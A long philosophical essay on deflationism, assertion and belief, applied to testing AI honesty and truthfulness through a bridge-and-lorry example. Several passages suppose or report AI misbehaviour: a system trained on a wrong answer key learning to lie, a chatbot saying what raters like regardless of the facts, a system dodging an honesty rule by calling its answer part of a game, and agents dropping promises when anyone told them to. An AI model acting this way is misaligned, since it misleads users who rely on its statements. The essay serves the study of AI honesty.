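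The last line no longer holds if "warranted" replaces "true". If the sign has fallen off the bridge and no records survive, nobody has a warrant for saying the bridge can carry the lorry, but it does not follow that anybody has a warrant for saying it can't. So "true" and "warranted" cannot mean the same thing.

Yet truth and warrant guide speakers in the same direction. A reason to think it true that the bridge can carry the lorry is a reason to assert that it can, and vice versa. Wright concludes that truth is a separate norm, since speakers pursue it by pursuing warrant but can achieve one without the other. He thinks that if an assertion can be correct independently of the evidence for it, its correctness must consist in something, so truth is a substantive property after all.

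Field and Horwich reply that "true" is still only helping people to generalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who sincerely believes that snow is green, has good evidence for it, and says so. Her assertion is open to criticism because she asserted that snow is green when snow is not green. A norm covering all such mistakes would be:

*For every p, if someone asserts that p when it is not the case that p, the assertion is open to criticism.*

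English speakers again lack the variable, so they say an assertion is open to criticism if what it asserts is not true. Field agrees with Wright that this norm goes beyond warrant. He sees no difficulty in people wanting all their beliefs to be true in the deflationist's sense, or badgering others to want the same.

Horwich explains why people would want their beliefs to be true. A driver who wants to get a lorry to the far bank will act on the belief that driving across will get it there, and so has a reason to want to believe this only if driving across will get it there. The same holds for other beliefs that guide action directly. Any belief might serve as a premise in reasoning towards one of these, so people have a reason to want all their beliefs to be true. This explanation appeals to lorries, goals and inferences, without attributing a nature to truth.

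Wright thinks this misses the point. He agrees that the schema explains why truth is a norm, but argues in *Response to Commentators* (1996) that this only shows that deflationists are committed to a norm they cannot accommodate. They cannot say that nothing ever meets the norm, as some philosophers say about moral standards, because they agree that "Snow is white" is true. Wright thinks that if nobody can say anything illuminating about what meeting the norm consists in, that would support Gottlob Frege's view that truth is real but indefinable.

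Horwich asks what Wright means by a real property. If any ordinary predicate stands for one, minimalists already agree that truth is a real property. If a real property must have an underlying nature, Horwich thinks Wright has not shown that a norm must have one. Suppose people introduced a new word by stipulating that it applies to the proposition that snow is white if and only if snow is white, and so on for every other proposition. The word would express a norm in Wright's sense, but the cases in which it applied would seem to have nothing in common. Wright answers that a property can have a general nature even if what it takes to have that property varies from case to case. For example, people fulfil their educational potential in very different ways, but there may still be a general account of what fulfilling it is. This reply shows only that truth could have a general nature.

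In *Truth Wronged*, Rumfitt (1995) argues instead that Wright overlooked denial. Speakers can have a warrant for asserting something or a warrant for denying it, which Rumfitt calls an anti-warrant. Someone who merely lacks evidence about the bridge has neither. Rumfitt proposes that people may call a sentence "not true" when they have an anti-warrant for it. "Is true" and "is not true" would then be devices for endorsing and rejecting claims, governed only by the norms for justified assertion and denial.

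Wright replies that the problem returns one step later. If it is not the case that "The bridge can carry the lorry" is not true, then "The bridge cannot carry the lorry" is not true. If we replace "not true" with "anti-warranted", this inference fails when there is no evidence either way, because lacking grounds to deny that the bridge can carry the lorry does not give us grounds to deny that it can't. This shows that "not true" doesn't mean "anti-warranted". But Rumfitt's rule is about when speakers may use "not true", so it doesn't have to supply a synonym.

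Wright made a similar concession in 2022. He had long thought his argument watertight, but now accepts that the contrast between "true" and "warranted" might reflect only further norms for using statements, such as norms for withholding, retracting and denying them. A deflationist can then insist that "true" marks no status that some assertions have and others lack. Wright finds this position "desperate and unmotivated" as a general philosophy of truth, but knows of no successful argument that it is incoherent. He also accepts that a community could introduce a word purely for endorsing claims it did not spell out, but he doubts that our word "true" is like that.

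Others have tried to separate the norm from the metaphysics. Weiss, in *Minimalism deflated*, accepts the details of Wright's argument but holds that truth can be independent of warrant without being substantial. Horwich, in *Is truth a normative concept?*, distinguishes concepts that have implications for what people should do from concepts whose function is normative, and puts truth in the first group. "Poisonous," for example, has implications for what people should eat, but its function is to describe. Huw Price thinks Horwich is right on the immediate point but Wright is right in the larger dispute, because truth is normative in a way that Horwich's view doesn't explain.

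Wright's argument does not seem to refute deflationism, but even if it did, that would not matter much to a developer, because Wright derives the norm of truth from the schema and so can state truthfulness exactly as Horwich does. The argument is more useful as a warning against replacing truthfulness with the rule that a system should assert only what its evidence supports. That rule also avoids the word "true", but a system could follow it and still pass on the mistake in the survey.

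### Why the two norms feel the same to the speaker

Wright's point that speakers pursue truth by pursuing warrant has a parallel in belief. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people answer the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" by considering the same things they would consider if asked whether there will be one. They think about governments and armies rather than their own minds. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because people look through the question about belief to the question about the world.

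Suppose a bridge inspector tries to follow the rule "Say only what you believe". To find out whether they believe the bridge can carry the lorry, they consider the sign, the steel and the survey, and say it can if that is their conclusion. An inspector who tries to follow the rule "Say only what is so" considers the same evidence and gives the same answer. If the survey is wrong, both make the same mistake, and neither can correct it by trying harder to follow their rule with the evidence they have. Both rules also exclude lying, since nobody who is trying to say only what is so will say what they think is not so. This helps explain why Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost without exception.

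The two rules can still differ on whether to look for more evidence. An inspector who believes that the bridge is strong enough can honestly say so at once, but one who cares about saying only what is so has a reason to check the survey again first, because the belief might be wrong.

Transparency also has limits. People sometimes sincerely conclude one thing while their behaviour suggests that they believe another. An inspector might declare a bridge safe but refuse to walk across it. Evans was also describing people, so researchers would have to find out by experiment whether a language model arrives at its answer to "Do you believe that the bridge is safe?" in the same way as its answer to "Is the bridge safe?"

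Transparency does not help anyone else find out what the speaker believes. The driver cannot find out by looking at the bridge whether the system believes it is strong enough. A trainer therefore needs different evidence for each norm. A trainer who rewards honesty will reward honest mistakes, while one who rewards truthfulness will penalise them but reward a correct answer that the system gave in order to mislead.

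In practice, a trainer who aims at truthfulness compares answers with ground truth, meaning the answers that the training process treats as correct, which may be wrong. If the answer key gives the limit as 12 tonnes and the system correctly believes it is 8, the trainer will reward the system for answers that match the key. The system may come to believe the key, or it may learn to lie. An instruction to say only what is so would not have had this effect, because the system would have followed it by relying on its own beliefs.

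If the system is honest and says "Yes, it can", the driver can infer that the system believes the bridge can carry the lorry. To infer that the bridge can carry the lorry, the driver also needs to know that the system's beliefs about bridges are true. The system's honesty doesn't establish this, so the driver needs other evidence, such as the system's record on other bridges.

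## Assertion: what counts as a system saying something

Honesty limits only what a system asserts, so the driver learns nothing from the system's honesty unless "Yes, it can" was an assertion. The same words could have been a guess or a line in a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. This is right, but it doesn't explain how claiming differs from guessing or storytelling. When philosophers try to explain the difference, they often use the word "true". If they cannot avoid it, identifying assertions may require a theory of truth, contrary to step 4 of the proposal.

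### The challenge to deflationism

Bar-On and Simmons, in *Deflationism*, turn this into an objection, which they also developed in a 2007 paper. They start from an idea of Frege's. People can suppose that the bridge is closed, ask whether it is, or float it as a possibility. What sets assertion apart is that the speaker presents the proposition as true. The argument can be put in five steps:

1. To assert a proposition is to present it as true.
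2. So an account of what assertion is uses the concept of truth.
3. If the equivalence schema exhausts that concept, it should let us restate the account without "true".
4. It does not.
5. So there is more to the concept of truth than deflationists allow.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. The schema lets us shorten "It is true that the bridge is closed" to "The bridge is closed". But if we delete "as true" from "Smith presents as true the proposition that the bridge is closed", the remaining sentence would also describe Smith if he called the proposition a remote possibility or an outrageous suggestion.

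A. J. Ayer used assertion to explain truth, rather than the reverse, holding that to call something true is just to assert it. Frege's work contains the rebuttal. Someone who says "If it is true that the bridge is closed, the driver will be late" has not asserted that the bridge is closed, and neither has an actor who says "It is true that the bridge is closed" on stage. No word turns a sentence into an assertion, because people can say the same word without asserting anything.

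Bar-On and Simmons think their conclusion is compatible with truth having no substantive nature. If so, a developer might need the concept of truth to explain assertion, but would still not have to choose between correspondence and coherence theories. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, however, argue that if the concept of truth helps to explain what assertion is, then the word "true" does more than help people generalise, and deflationism as a whole is wrong.

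### Replies to the challenge

Armour-Garb and Woodbridge offer deflationists three strategies. One is to deny that assertion can be analysed at all, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that knowledge can be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Presenting something as true would then be a mark of assertion rather than what assertion consists in, just as being a featherless biped distinguishes humans from other known living things but isn't what makes them human. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a chatbot has asserted something.

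Another strategy is to analyse assertion without appealing to truth. Williamson holds that assertion is the speech act defined by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Speakers who break the rule still make assertions, but are open to criticism. Williamson does not define knowledge in terms of truth, so his analysis does not rely on truth indirectly. Robert Brandom instead explains assertion through the commitments that speakers take on and the claims they are entitled to make. Bar-On and Simmons object that Brandom equates asserting with putting something forward as true. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge reply that he uses this phrase only as a label for something he explains without it. This strategy looks the most promising, because a single workable analysis would meet the challenge, and developers could also use it to decide what to look for.

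The remaining strategy is to accept that to assert is to present as true, but to restate this without the word "true". Someone who asserts that snow is white presents the world as being such that, in it, snow is white. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge prefer this to "presents snow as white" because people can assert that Vulcan is a planet even though there is no Vulcan to present. But a novelist also presents a world in which things are a certain way. Someone making an assertion presents the actual world as really being like that, and the strategy relies on the word "presents" to capture this difference without explaining it.

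Wyatt suggests in *Two solutions for deflationism* that presenting a proposition as true typically means uttering a sentence that expresses it, intending the audience to believe that it is true. Anyone who intends the audience to believe it is true that the bridge is closed also intends them to believe that the bridge is closed, so the account does not need the word "true". But it does not fit some assertions, such as a suspect's confession to detectives who have already watched the crime on video, because the suspect is not trying to convince them of anything.

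Wyatt gives a better reply in *Truth vanishes again* (2023), using a suggestion by the philosopher Neri Marsili that presenting a proposition as true means performing a speech act that is correct only if the proposition is true. By the schema, an assertion that Wellington is windy is then correct only if Wellington is windy, and this condition doesn't use the word "true". This answers step 4 directly, but it may not separate assertions from guesses. Wyatt says that conjectures lack this condition of correctness, yet a driver who guesses that the bridge is closed has guessed wrongly if it is open.

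The challenge therefore shows that deflationists need some account of how assertion differs from other ways of putting a proposition forward, and developers need one too. It does not show that assertion requires an inflationary theory of truth.

### Taking responsibility and expressing belief

An utterance may count as an assertion because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Howat's *Constituting Assertion* traces this idea to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote in 1908 about oaths sworn before a magistrate. Peirce thought that anyone who genuinely asserts something accepts consequences if it proves untrue, and that an oath makes this obvious. He contrasted such assertions with "I am perfectly delighted to see you", which nobody relies on because nobody is punished for saying it falsely.

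Howat argues that this account needs the concept of truth, because the speaker takes responsibility for the *truth* of what they say. But Armour-Garb and Woodbridge point out that William Alston described the same responsibility as responsibility for its being the case that p. An engineer who asserts that the bridge can carry 10 tonnes takes responsibility for the bridge being able to carry 10 tonnes. The word "true" is useful only for saying this about all assertions at once, as in the rule for truthfulness.

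Taking responsibility is not enough for assertion, since an insurer who agrees to pay if a bridge collapses has not asserted that it will stand. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, therefore requires speakers to take on the commitment by explicitly presenting a proposition as true. Cull, in *When Alston Met Brandom*, combines responsibility with a requirement that the speech act explicitly present the asserted content. A developer who wants to avoid the word "true" could adopt Cull's version.

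The main alternative explains assertion through belief. Pagin (2022), in *Assertion, assumption, and deduction*, notes that Frege thought of assertion as the outer sign of an inner judgement. If this means that an output is an assertion only when the system believes it, then a lie is not an assertion, and even a system that lied constantly would satisfy the honesty rule. Bernard Williams avoided this result by tying assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". His account allows for lies but still requires the speaker to have beliefs.

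That requirement can lead to circular reasoning. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes one common approach to machine belief, which is to ascribe whatever beliefs best explain the system's behaviour. Most of a chatbot's behaviour is text. If researchers need to know its beliefs to decide which of its outputs are assertions, and need to know its assertions to work out its beliefs, they cannot establish either first.

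They may also end up with a test that no system can fail. If a system says that the bridge can carry the lorry, and a tester concludes from this alone that it believes so, the statement is bound to match the belief. To avoid this, the tester needs other evidence of belief, such as which route the system chooses when it has to get a lorry across the river itself. The tester also needs a way to identify assertions that does not depend on belief, which is a good reason for developers to prefer an account based on responsibility.

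### Whether language models can assert anything

A common argument is that language models cannot make assertions because assertion requires beliefs and intentions, which they lack. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses this argument without treating it as settled. Its conclusion is about apologies, which it says require agency and social standing that a chatbot could lack even if it could make assertions.

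Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that current language models cannot assert, but thinks this common argument misses the point. Opponents of the argument can call a model's outputs "quasi-assertions" and say that people learn from them in the same way as they do from assertions. Supporters of machine assertion give the example of an airport announcement, which tells passengers the same thing whether a person or a computer makes it.

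Almotahari instead bases the argument on respect. When people pass on knowledge by assertion, they cooperate, which involves being disposed to take proper account of the listener's aims in the conversation. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect and argues that someone who benefits from it in a joint project ought to return it. But we do not owe such respect to present-day language models, so they cannot be showing it to us. Almotahari concludes that they are not cooperative speakers and therefore cannot assert.

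This argument relies on a moral judgement about what we owe to language models, and someone who thought that models do take users' aims into account could use the same reasoning to reject that judgement. Almotahari also uses "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge, and accepts that others may use the word more broadly. A developer could accept the whole argument and still apply the honesty rule to quasi-assertions, because a false one misleads a driver who trusts it just as a false assertion would.

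*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, that this is a kind of causal understanding, and that language models cannot learn causal relations. The last premise is hard to reconcile with language-model agents that find a fault in a program by changing one thing at a time and observing the result. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes the more radical argument that the outputs have no meaning, which would also rule out assertion.

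On the other side, *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar makes an assertion, but a defective one, because it presents itself as in a position to know. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) describes the view that many speech acts are inappropriate for language systems because the systems lack bodies and a psychology, but that statements about how things are can still serve users' purposes.

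If assertion means taking responsibility, chatbots are a difficult case because they cannot be fined or lose friends. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that models only simulate assertion, because their outputs come from statistical regularities rather than from taking part in practices of commitment and entitlement. But how a system produces text doesn't settle whether it can keep track of commitments, which researchers can test directly.

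Two 2026 papers do so for promises, which also make a speaker answerable to someone. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies the old principle that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot carry it out. Whether an agent can do so depends on how its developer has set it up. An agent that promises to check the bridge tomorrow makes an empty promise if it cannot carry the promise over to its next session. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after being released by the people they had made them to. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. The agents did better when they had an explicit rule about who could release them and a record of each promise, which they could keep themselves. The chats were scripted, and promises are not assertions, but the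 results suggest that models keep track of commitments unreliably and that designers can correct much of this with such rules and records.

The company that provides the system can also take responsibility for what it says. One version of this view treats outputs as proxy assertions, which the system makes on somebody else's behalf. But honesty would then seem to require that the outputs match the company's beliefs, and the company may have no beliefs about this bridge. A developer who wants to compare the outputs with the system's own beliefs has to treat the system as the speaker, even if the company is responsible for its mistakes. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues more generally that these disputes conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. It seems possible to hold a system to a rule about assertions without deciding whether it is a full member of the community of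 speakers.

### Stories, characters, advertisements, quotations and reasoning

The grammar of an output does not show whether it is an assertion. In an example from Bar-On and Simmons, a logic teacher writes "Fred has flat feet" on the board to show how to put it into symbols, and asserts nothing. A witness who answers "No" when asked about a murder asserts something without using a full sentence. Similarly, an agent that ticks a box marked "tests passed" asserts that the tests passed, while a model that translates "The bridge is safe" into French does not assert that the bridge is safe.

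Fiction is usually easy to classify. If a user asks for a story and the model writes that a 10-tonne lorry crossed the bridge, nobody is entitled to rely on the story when deciding whether to drive across. But if the model adds that it based the story on a real crossing in 1987, it has made an assertion about the real bridge.

Playing a character is a harder case, because a character can serve two different purposes. In a game of Werewolf, "I am a villager" is only a move, and the other players are not entitled to rely on it. A haulage company might instead give its chatbot the name Anna and a cheerful personality. When Anna tells a driver the weight limit, the driver is supposed to rely on it, so her statement counts as an assertion despite the invented name.

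Some researchers think that a language model is always playing a character, even when it acts as a helpful assistant. Thormann notes that the beliefs and desires that explain its behaviour might then belong to the character rather than the model. On an account based on responsibility, the assistant's answers can still be assertions, because drivers rely on them in the same way. But the developer has to decide whether to compare those answers with the character's beliefs or the model's. Experiments on role-playing models provide evidence about whether the two differ.

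When a model drafts an advertisement saying that a company's vans can carry 10 tonnes, it is offering text to the company, which makes the claim if it publishes the advertisement. The model would be making an assertion if it told the company that the figure was correct. It would also be making one if it worked as a sales agent and sent the same sentence to customers itself, because they would have no reason to treat it as a draft. The honesty rule would let a model write advertisements that it believes to be false, as long as someone else publishes them. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a further rule against helping others to deceive.

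A model that says "The council's survey gives a limit of 12 tonnes" asserts something about the survey. It does not explicitly assert that the limit is 12 tonnes, although a driver who asked for the limit will probably take it that way. Whether an honest system may mislead people with true statements is a separate question. Summaries are less clear, because a model may name the survey in its first sentence and then give ten figures without mentioning it again. The reader then has to work out whether the model endorses them.

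Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. "Suppose the limit is 12 tonnes" is plainly not an assertion. "The limit is 12 tonnes. No, that was the old sign" is harder to classify, because the first sentence looks like a claim but the model withdraws it before anyone has relied on it. On Wyatt's first account, that sentence is not an assertion if the model does not intend anyone to believe it. Peirce might have disagreed, because he thought even solitary judgement involves pressing a truth on one's future self.

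The choice of what counts as an assertion affects how researchers test for honesty. Xiao and colleagues, for example, treat an agent's reasoning as evidence of its judgement. If the reasoning consists of assertions, it might be dishonest too, and researchers would need further evidence before using it to establish what the agent believes.

### What a designer has to decide

A designer could start with a rule like this: a system asserts that the bridge can carry the lorry if it explicitly presents this to the driver in a setting where the driver is entitled to rely on it and to hold the system or its provider responsible if the bridge cannot carry the lorry. The rule mentions neither truth nor the system's beliefs. It covers Anna's answer and the ticked box but excludes the story and the translation.

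To apply the rule, the designer must specify the settings in which users may rely on what the system says, and how a conversation moves into and out of them. If a driver in the middle of a game asks "But seriously, can I take the lorry across?", the answer should count as an assertion. Whether an answer counts should depend on what the driver could reasonably understand, not on what the system intended. Otherwise a system could tell the driver that the bridge was safe and escape the honesty rule by treating its answer as part of the game.

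The designer also has to decide whether the rule applies to reasoning that the user can see, and whose beliefs count when the system speaks as a character or for a company. Someone also has to specify exactly what each output asserts. "Yes, probably" might assert that the bridge can carry the lorry, or only that this is likely, and a system with a credence of 0.6 that the bridge can carry it might be honest on one reading and dishonest on the other. Even a plain "yes" asserts something about this bridge only if the system's words are about it.

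## Belief and content: whether they can be explained without truth

Even if "Yes, it can" is an assertion, it is honest only if the system has a belief with the same content. Many philosophers hold that belief and content cannot be explained without appealing to truth. If they are right, step 4 of the proposal is false.

An account of belief can use the word "true" without threatening step 4, as long as it uses the word only to generalise. To refute step 4, a philosopher has to show that belief or content depends on truth in a way the equivalence schema cannot account for.

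### True beliefs and successful action

Mary wants to get to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. She will probably get there if her belief is true, but probably not if the party is really at 1001 Southside Avenue. The truth of her belief seems to explain her success, and if truth explains things, it seems to be a property with a nature of its own. Philosophers call this the success argument. A belief is, among other things, a state that people act on, so if we need truth to explain how beliefs lead to success, we may also need it to explain what beliefs are.

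Deflationists have an easy answer in Mary's case, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She got to the party because she believed that it was at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue. This explanation mentions Mary and the party but not truth. Horwich works through a similar case step by step:

1. Bill wants a beer and believes that if he nods, he will get one.
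2. People who want something and think an action will get it for them normally do it, so Bill nods.
3. Bill's belief is true so, by the equivalence schema, if he nods, he will get a beer.
4. Bill gets a beer.

Truth comes in only at step 3, where the schema immediately exchanges it for a claim about nodding.

Horwich extends this to degrees of belief. Suppose that reaching the far bank is worth 10 to a driver, falling into the river is worth −100, and turning back is worth 0. With a credence of 0.9 that the bridge will hold, the driver expects crossing to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and turns back. With a credence of 0.99, the expected value is 8.9, and the driver crosses. If the bridge will hold, crossing is worth 10, so the higher credence gives the better estimate and the better decision. This explanation again refers to whether the bridge will hold, without mentioning truth.

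In 1978 Hilary Putnam gave a more general version of the argument. People tend to achieve their goals when their beliefs about how to achieve them are true. Many of these beliefs are true, so people tend to achieve certain goals. The first claim covers beliefs that nobody has yet had, which makes it look like a law of nature about truth. Horwich and Stephen Leeds reply that it only sums up an endless list of claims, none of which mentions truth. If Mary believes that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and it is there, she will get what she wants. If she believes that it is at 17 Elm Street and it is there, she will get what she wants. People need the word "true" to state the whole list.

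Nic Damnjanovic questions whether a property can appear in a causal generalisation without playing a causal role. Metal objects conduct electricity, and most people would conclude that being metal explains why an object conducts. The same reasoning would make truth an explanatory property. But Damnjanovic also offers deflationists a way to accept this conclusion, since on some accounts of explanation a property can help to explain things without having an underlying nature.

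Philip Kitcher thinks the endless list leaves out a pattern. A driver with an accurate map can reach hundreds of addresses. This seems to be because the map fits the town, rather than because the driver was right about Elm Street, right about Northside Avenue, and so on. According to Lee (2013), in *Kitcher's Explanatory Demand and the Appropriate-Means Requirement on Successful Action*, Kitcher wants to know why the action a person expects to work is the one that does work, and holds that the answer requires truth as correspondence.

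In *Truth: explanation, success, and coincidence* (2018), Gamester makes the difficulty more precise with the example of a game show. The host puts a cheque for a million pounds in one of two boxes, and contestants win the money if they choose that box.

- Alison sees the cheque go into box X, chooses box X and wins.
- Bryan sees the cheque go into box X, but someone secretly moves it to box Y. Bryan chooses box X and gets nothing.
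- Callum is in the same position as Bryan and also chooses box X. An eccentric billionaire in the audience happens to love box X, and is so pleased that she gives Callum a million pounds.

Alison and Callum both believed that choosing box X would bring them a million pounds, and for both of them it did. Horwich's style of explanation therefore fits them equally well. But only Callum's success was a coincidence. An inflationist can say that Alison succeeded because her beliefs were true, including the one about where the cheque was. A deflationist might want to say that Alison's reasons for expecting to win matched the facts that made her win. Gamester replies that deflationists are not entitled to say this, because they deny that such a match explains anything.

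The best reply comes from Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, who agrees with the critics that an endless list is not enough. A force of 2 newtons gives a 4-kilogram ball an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, and an 8-kilogram ball half that. Newton's second law does more than list such facts, because it shows that they hold for the same reason. Wrenn proposes a comparable law for belief:

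*For every subject S, every state b and every p: if b is S's belief that p, then b disposes S to act as if p.*

To act as if p is to do things that would ordinarily succeed if p, and would not otherwise. So if S acts on a belief that p, and p, then S ordinarily succeeds. In ordinary English, this means that people who act on true beliefs ordinarily succeed. Wrenn's law explains the items on the list without mentioning truth.

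This also lets Wrenn accept part of what the critics say. "Belief" can mean either a state that somebody is in or the proposition that they believe. The truth of the proposition that the party is on Northside Avenue explains nothing beyond what the party's being there explains. But hearing that Mary was in a state whose content, whatever it was, was true can still be informative.

Callum is a harder case for the law than Wrenn's discussion of coincidences suggests. Callum's belief that choosing box X would bring a million pounds was true, so the law applies to his success as well. The coincidence occurred earlier, when he inferred this belief from a false one about the cheque. Gamester considers this answer and objects that deflationists cannot explain why the belief's truth should matter to Callum's success. Wrenn's law gives them an explanation.

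The law uses a variable in place of a sentence, which Horwich tries to avoid. Some critics think we can understand such variables only through the concept of truth. Wrenn answers that the purpose of the concept is to stand in for these variables, so the critics' point would not show that truth has a nature. In an earlier paper, *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn argued that correspondence theorists are no better off, because the causal connections they think link words to things do not explain why actions succeed.

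Wrenn's law is useful to a developer because it describes what beliefs do. A system that believes the bridge can carry the lorry will tend to act in ways that succeed if the bridge can carry it, such as sending its own lorries across. But whether an action succeeds depends on the system's goals. If a chatbot's only goal is to get high ratings from drivers, saying "Yes, it can" succeeds when drivers like the answer, whether or not the bridge is strong enough. The answer would then be poor evidence of what the chatbot believes about the bridge, and a tester would need to know its goals as well as its behaviour.

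### Belief's aim at truth

If the bridge turns out to be weak, someone who believed it was strong enough was mistaken, but someone who only imagined that it was, assumed it for the sake of argument, or hoped so was not. The philosopher David Velleman explains this difference by saying that to believe a proposition is to take it to be true, with the aim of doing so only if it is true. His account uses the concept of truth to explain what belief is, so it threatens step 4 more directly than the success argument does.

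Armour-Garb and Woodbridge suggest that deflationists can deal with belief in the same three ways as assertion. First, deflationists can treat belief as unanalysable, and its aim at truth as a sign by which we recognise it. This is no more helpful to a developer than the corresponding view of assertion. Second, they can analyse belief by its causes and effects, as a state that perception and other states bring about and that combines with desires to produce action. Third, they can keep Velleman's account but reword it, so that to believe something is to take the world to be a certain way, with the aim of doing so only if the world is that way.

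The rewording seems to preserve everything plausible in Velleman's account. Someone who believes that the bridge is strong enough is mistaken if it is not strong enough, and we need "true" only to say the same about every belief. We still have to explain what it means for a belief to aim at truth. An inspector's belief that the bridge is strong enough aims at truth in the sense that it responds to evidence. The inspector would give up the belief on finding a crack in the steel, but would not give up a daydream about the bridge for that reason.

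Machines can have states that respond to evidence in this way. Sceptics object that language models learn only to predict the next word, or to produce answers that people rate highly, and that neither of these is an aim at truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a training process rewards with how a system meets the demand. Evolution rewarded human beings for leaving descendants, and they came to keep track of the truth about many things because it helped. A model might likewise keep track of facts because this helps it to predict text. (For this reason, accuracy is one of the standards that they propose for machine belief.)

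The requirement is still worth having because it excludes some states that look like beliefs. Suppose a model has an internal state that normally comes before the answer "Yes, it can", but the state depends entirely on whether the driver seems to want that answer. Surveys, signs and cracks in the steel make no difference to it. The state seems to be about the driver's wishes, and a "Yes, it can" that results from it does not express a belief about the bridge. But people have wishful beliefs too, so requiring beliefs to respond only to evidence would be too strict.

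### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson connected belief and truth in another way. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or an interpreter. A visitor to France who knows no French might notice that people say "Le pont est fermé" when the barrier at the bridge is down. The sentence could mean that the bridge is closed, if the speakers are right. But it could also mean that the bridge is open, if they are always wrong about the bridge. The visitor can't choose between these readings without knowing what the speakers believe, and can't find out what they believe without knowing what their sentences mean.

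Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out what they mean from there. He thought interpreters had to make this assumption. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he argued that people can have a false belief about something only if they have many true beliefs that identify what they are wrong about. If a system thinks that the bridge is a liquid, that it is alive and that it can be eaten, it becomes doubtful that these are beliefs about the bridge at all.

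If Davidson is right, a creature has beliefs only if most of them are true. Davidson also thought that truth was indispensable for explaining meaning, and rejected deflationism. But the principle of charity doesn't seem to require anything a deflationist would reject. An interpreter who follows it ascribes the belief that the barrier is down mostly to people looking at a barrier that is down, and the belief that it is raining mostly to people standing in the rain. "Most of their beliefs are true" generalises over such cases. Davidson held that nobody can define truth, so even a developer who accepted his whole view would not have to choose between correspondence and coherence.

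The principle of charity also needs some correction, because an interpreter should sometimes expect mistakes, as Richard Grandy pointed out in 1973. If a system has read only a survey that wrongly gives the bridge's limit as 12 tonnes, it makes more sense to credit the system with the false belief that the limit is 12 tonnes than with a true belief it could not have acquired. Interpreters who follow this advice ask what the subject could reasonably believe given its evidence, but they still need to know a good deal about the subject's surroundings.

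Charity is a bigger problem for the motives behind the proposal than for step 4. Testing for honesty was appealing partly because the tester would not have to judge what is so. But an interpreter who follows Davidson has to judge this from the start, because they work out what a subject believes partly by looking at the bridge, the barrier and the rain. This rarely requires taking sides on controversial questions. Two people can only disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces employment if they agree on a lot about wages and jobs. A tester can therefore use uncontroversial facts to work out what a system means by "wage", and then find out what it believes about the controversial question without answering it.

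Herrmann and Levinstein think methods like Davidson's are not enough for language models, because a model's behaviour is mainly text and it is unclear whether the model has preferences. They therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. Agents that carry out long tasks now provide more behaviour to interpret than the chatbots Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind, though much of it is still text or code.

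### What makes a statement and a belief say the same thing

Even if a system clearly has beliefs, it is honest only if what it says has the same content as something it believes. The most widely held account is that content consists in truth conditions. On this account, "Le pont est fermé" means that the bridge is closed because it is true if and only if the bridge is closed. Davidson showed how a theory of this kind could derive the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences from a finite vocabulary. Many linguists now identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. A statement would then match a belief if the two were true in exactly the same situations.

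The sets of situations are rather coarse for this purpose, since they do not distinguish the belief that a box holds twelve eggs from the belief that it holds 2² × 3 eggs. But the most important objection here is that deflationists may not be entitled to explain content by truth conditions at all.

Michael Dummett raised this objection in 1959. Consider the following:

*"Le pont est fermé" is true if and only if the bridge is closed.*

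Someone who already understands "true" can learn from this equivalence what the French sentence means, and someone who already understands the sentence can learn something about "true". But someone who understands neither can't learn about either from it. Horwich compares this to having "a single equation and two unknowns", like trying to find x and y from x + y = 10. Deflationists use such equivalences to explain truth, so it seems they cannot also use them to explain meaning. If truth conditions are the only way to explain meaning, deflationists seem unable to explain it.

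Horwich accepts that he needs an account of meaning that does not rely on truth, but he argues that truth conditions would not explain understanding anyway. Suppose someone understands "Tachyons can travel back in time" by linking the sentence with the possible situation in which it would be true. (Tachyons are hypothetical particles that travel faster than light.) The person must already be able to represent that situation in thought. It would then be simpler to say that the sentence has the same meaning as this mental representation, without mentioning truth. The representation's own meaning must also be explained, and if it comes from another link of the same kind, the explanation never ends. The same difficulty would arise in explaining the content of a machine's internal states this way.

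Deflationists have offered several accounts of content that do without truth. Horwich holds that a word's meaning consists in the basic regularities that explain how people use it. One such regularity is that people accept "That is blue" when they are looking at something blue. People understand a sentence if they understand its words and how the words fit together. Anyone who understands the sentence and has the concept of truth can work out its truth conditions, so knowing the truth conditions results from understanding the sentence rather than explaining it.

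Brandom holds that a claim gets its content from its role in inference, which consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, the claim that a bridge is closed follows from the claim that the council has closed every bridge in town, implies that lorries must go another way, and rules out that the bridge is open to all traffic. On this account, a system's answer would match its belief if the two played the same role in reasoning.

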